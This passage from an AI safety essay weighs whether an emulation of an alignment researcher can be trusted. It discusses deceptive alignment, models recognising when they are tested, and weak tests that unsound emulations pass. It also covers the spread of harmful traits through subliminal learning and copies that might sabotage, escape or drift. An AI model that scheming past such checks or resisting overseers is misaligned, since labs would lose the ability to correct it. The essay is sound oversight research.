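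Cohen and Hutter's best reply is that a learner has to account for all its data. If it took people for perfect optimizers in a few situations, it would still have to model them as acting like people in the rest, which is more complicated than assuming they always act like people. They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that includes taking over the world to be sure of success. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is far from optimal in this sense.

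This convincingly answers the prediction of a takeover, but not a milder version of Krueger's worry. Suppose a researcher's record contains thousands of routine choices and only three decisions about whether to halt a project. The rule "halt if the results are at risk" might explain those three decisions just as well as the researcher's actual reasons, such as the danger to other people. An emulation that learned the rule would be more single-minded than the researcher in the cases that matter most, and the rest of the record would not correct it.

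Evan Hubinger and colleagues made another of the arguments, known as deceptive alignment, also in 2019. Training might happen to produce a network with a goal-seeking part that understands it is in training. This part would have a reason to imitate the researcher well, because training would then leave it unchanged and it could pursue its goal after deployment. Such a network would fit the researcher's record as well as an honest imitation does, so the record can't rule it out. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen and drew their examples from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

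The first of Cohen and Hutter's two main replies is that the hidden part would have no reason to believe in a lasting world that it could influence, because nothing it did during training had a visible effect outside the calculation it belonged to. They reply similarly to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that good prediction needs a goal-seeking component to decide what to pay attention to, and that this component would try to gain control of more resources.

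The second reply is that training should gradually replace the hidden schemer with something that helps, because training keeps adjusting the network's numbers to improve its predictions. While training lasts, the schemer's only useful job is to approve the output of whichever part works out what the human would do, and they say a rock could do that. They are less sure of this reply because it depends on how the network is built, and they say it isn't conclusive.

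The first reply applies to a learner that starts from nothing, so it is less reassuring for the kind of emulation a lab is likely to build. A developer would more probably start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about how companies train, test and deploy AI systems. Such a model wouldn't have to learn about the outside world through the effects of its own outputs. Many of these models have also been through reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter see only a small risk from imitators, in stark contrast to the risk they see from agents trained with reinforcement learning to plan over the long term.

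In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth proposes building an AI system by learning to imitate one person, but suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. Wyeth also mentions a follow-up paper in which Cohen and others are more pessimistic about how imitators generalize.

Avoiding extinction is a much weaker standard than doing trustworthy research. The basic argument works because taking over the world is so unlike anything a human has done. But people do commit ordinary misconduct, such as exaggerating results, going easy on a friend's proposal, covering up a mistake and putting less effort into tasks they dislike. An emulation could do all of this more often than the original and still be a good imitation of a human. It could also pass the 40-memo test, which allows for large differences even in things the researcher can recognise. A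 lab could therefore accept everything Cohen and Hutter say and still have good reason to check every memo.

### How far a pass should change the lab's mind

Call an emulation sound if its motives would keep it doing honest work when nobody is checking, and unsound if they wouldn't. Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its emulation is sound. Sound emulations pass the test 95% of the time. Unsound ones pass 90% of the time, because they have learned from the same record and whatever is wrong with them rarely affects a memo. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an emulation is sound after it passes is

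0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475/0.925 ≈ 51%

The lab has learned almost nothing. If unsound emulations passed only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.475/0.525, or about 90%, that an emulation that passes is sound. Sound emulations pass equally often in both cases, so the value of a pass depends on how often unsound ones would fail.

| How often unsound emulations pass | Chance of soundness after a pass | Chance of soundness after a failure |
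|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the first row, a failure shifts the lab's view much more than a pass does. A lab that keeps adjusting an emulation until it passes therefore throws away the more informative result.

Repeating the test may not help much either. In the first row, each pass multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the results were independent, 100 passes would multiply the odds by more than 200, and the lab could be nearly certain. But an unsound emulation that behaves well whenever someone is watching will pass every test for the same reason, so 100 passes could provide little more evidence than one.

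This possibility is realistic because current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, as Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). A model that recognises a test won't necessarily use that knowledge to deceive anyone, but the lab can't assume that it behaves the same way outside tests.

To make a pass more informative, the lab needs situations in which unsound emulations would act differently from sound ones. It might ask for a memo on whether to continue a project when the honest answer would get the emulation switched off, or it might give the emulation access to files it shouldn't open. The researcher would write the honest memo and leave the files alone. An unsound emulation that recognized the test would do the same, so these situations have to look like ordinary work. The simplest way is to use ordinary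 work and have people thoroughly check a random sample afterwards.

### A judge who can see inside

A lab could also let the judge examine the emulation's internal states, which is roughly the highest level of access in the hierarchy that Dwork and colleagues describe. The argument is that the original researcher would accept correction from the lab, so an emulation that wouldn't must at some point form a plan that the researcher wouldn't form. A judge who can see that plan can object before the emulation acts on it. Noticing a bad plan shouldn't be harder than coming up with one, so a judge at least as capable as the emulation should be able to notice it.

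Looking inside an emulation can reveal motives that its memos don't show. Suppose the researcher has no settled view on borderline schemes and approves about half of them, more or less at random. The emulation also approves half, but it always picks the ones that would give AI systems more freedom. Unless someone sorts the memos by that feature, the two sets of decisions look the same. Someone who could see how the emulation was choosing would find the rule.

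In practice, the researcher is unlikely to be an ideal judge who misses nothing. A large model's internal states are a vast set of numbers, and being good at alignment research doesn't enable someone to read them. The lab would need tools to interpret the numbers, probably including other AI systems, and would then have to decide how far to trust those tools. Imagining an ideal judge helps in working out what a guarantee would require, but no lab can count on having one by the time it needs to decide.

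Some models write out reasoning that people can read before they answer, but it isn't always clear what the text means. In a 2025 essay on how human-like AI motives need to be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such transcripts from research by Apollo and OpenAI. He says they give him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind", though he considers it an open question how to interpret them.

Training the emulation until its internal states look innocent would cause the same problem as training it on the researcher's verdict, so a lab should keep at least one method of inspecting those states out of training.

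### Evidence from how the emulation was built

The 50% starting figure in the calculation was arbitrary, and with a weak test it determines nearly all of the final figure. A lab that began at 90% would still be within half a point of 90% after a pass. When outputs provide so little evidence, the lab has to base its confidence on something else, most obviously how the emulation was built.

If a brain scan captures the mechanisms that produce the researcher's behavior, the copy also has the researcher's motives, because those are part of the same mechanisms. A learned imitation is trained only on the researcher's behavior. Many different mechanisms could reproduce that behavior, so the one that training finds may not include the same motives.

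This advantage depends entirely on the quality of the scan. The Fudan simulation, with its guessed wiring, would be no more likely to have the scanned person's motives than a learned imitation. A builder who adjusted a poor scan until its memos matched the researcher's would also be relying on outputs again.

Wyeth suggests making a learned imitation easier to trust by training it on recordings of the person's brain activity as well as on their actions. The recordings would have to get older as training went on, since otherwise the system could read off what the person had just decided instead of learning to predict it. Wyeth also strongly advises against starting from a huge existing model. A system trained from scratch probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person, even if the other precautions failed. Wyeth admits that this approach would be considerably less efficient than the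 usual one, so a lab in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

The origin of the training data also matters. The proposer of the strong Turing test thinks a more capable AI system could generate much of the data for an imitation. An experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Subliminal Learning*, suggests that this could be risky. They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the lists contained nothing about animals.

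Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that tended to give harmful answers, the second model began to give some too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. A developer who wants to fill gaps in a researcher's record might well use a model related to the one being trained, because it is at hand.

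In such a case, the original researcher could read every document in the training data and find nothing wrong. The lab would need to know which models produced the text and whether the emulation descended from one of them. A developer can record this, but nobody could work it out by reading the memos.

Carlsmith doubts that an AI system has to work like a human to be safe. An image classifier can recognize cats in a way no human does and still be right about most new pictures. He imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in some odd cases but leads to the same behavior in every case that comes up. In his view, safety depends on whether the system turns down the dangerous options it actually meets, which it can do without exactly the right motives. He also thinks people who worry about strange behavior in today's models should give equal weight to how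 often those models behave well in new situations.

He accepts that unfamiliar motives make a system harder to predict on inputs nobody has tried. If developers knew that a system worked just as humans do, they could be more confident about its next answer, though he points out that this is only one possible source of confidence. On this view, a lab needn't reject a learned imitation for being unlike a brain. It would need other evidence, such as a long record of good behavior on varied and unfamiliar work, and more of it than a true copy would require.

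### Whether an exact copy would stay loyal

Suppose the lab somehow gets an exact copy of a researcher who has been loyal for 20 years. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks some people's emulations could be almost perfectly loyal. Even as a much faster copy, Wyeth would not expect to scheme against the original. But according to the essay, an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back the life it remembers. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it went insane.

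The first exception is uncomfortably close to the plan, since nobody has proposed paying the copies.

Copying a motive exactly can even create a conflict, because many wishes are about the person who has them. Wyeth wants to be the one solving mathematical problems, not just to see them solved. If a researcher looks forward to going home to their children, the copy will look forward to going home to the same children, but only one of them can have that place in the family. The researcher's loyalty to the lab may also depend on being paid and being free to resign, and the copy might have neither.

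The copy's power would change as well. Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI system acts against the people in charge of it:

- how satisfied it is with the best option they allow
- how averse it is to the methods it would have to use
- how much it wants to avoid the costs of failing
- how much it wants the power it could gain

An exact copy would start with the researcher's aversion to lying and sabotage. But it might be far less satisfied with its situation, and if it could think ten times as fast as anyone watching it, it would have less reason to fear that sabotage would fail. A researcher who has never considered sabotaging the lab may have been held back by conscience or by the near certainty of getting caught. Twenty years of good behavior fit both explanations, and even the researcher may not know which is true.

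Some people would be a poor choice to copy. One commenter on Wyeth's essay described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. Even a perfect copy of that executive would be very dangerous. Wyeth's answer is to emulate many people, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms, as they do now. A lab with a hundred copies of one researcher wouldn't have that protection.

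Even a copy that starts out loyal can change. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that people's values change over ten years, and that a copy running at ten times human speed would live through those ten years in one. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, but the commenter thought this was mostly because they judge the change by their new values. This matters for the lab because the original compared memos with the emulation as it was on the day of the test.

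The lab could restart every copy from its original state once a month. That would limit the drift, but it would also erase whatever the copy had learned, including progress on problems that take longer than a month. If an exact copy of a person found out about the restarts, it might see them as a good reason to stop cooperating.
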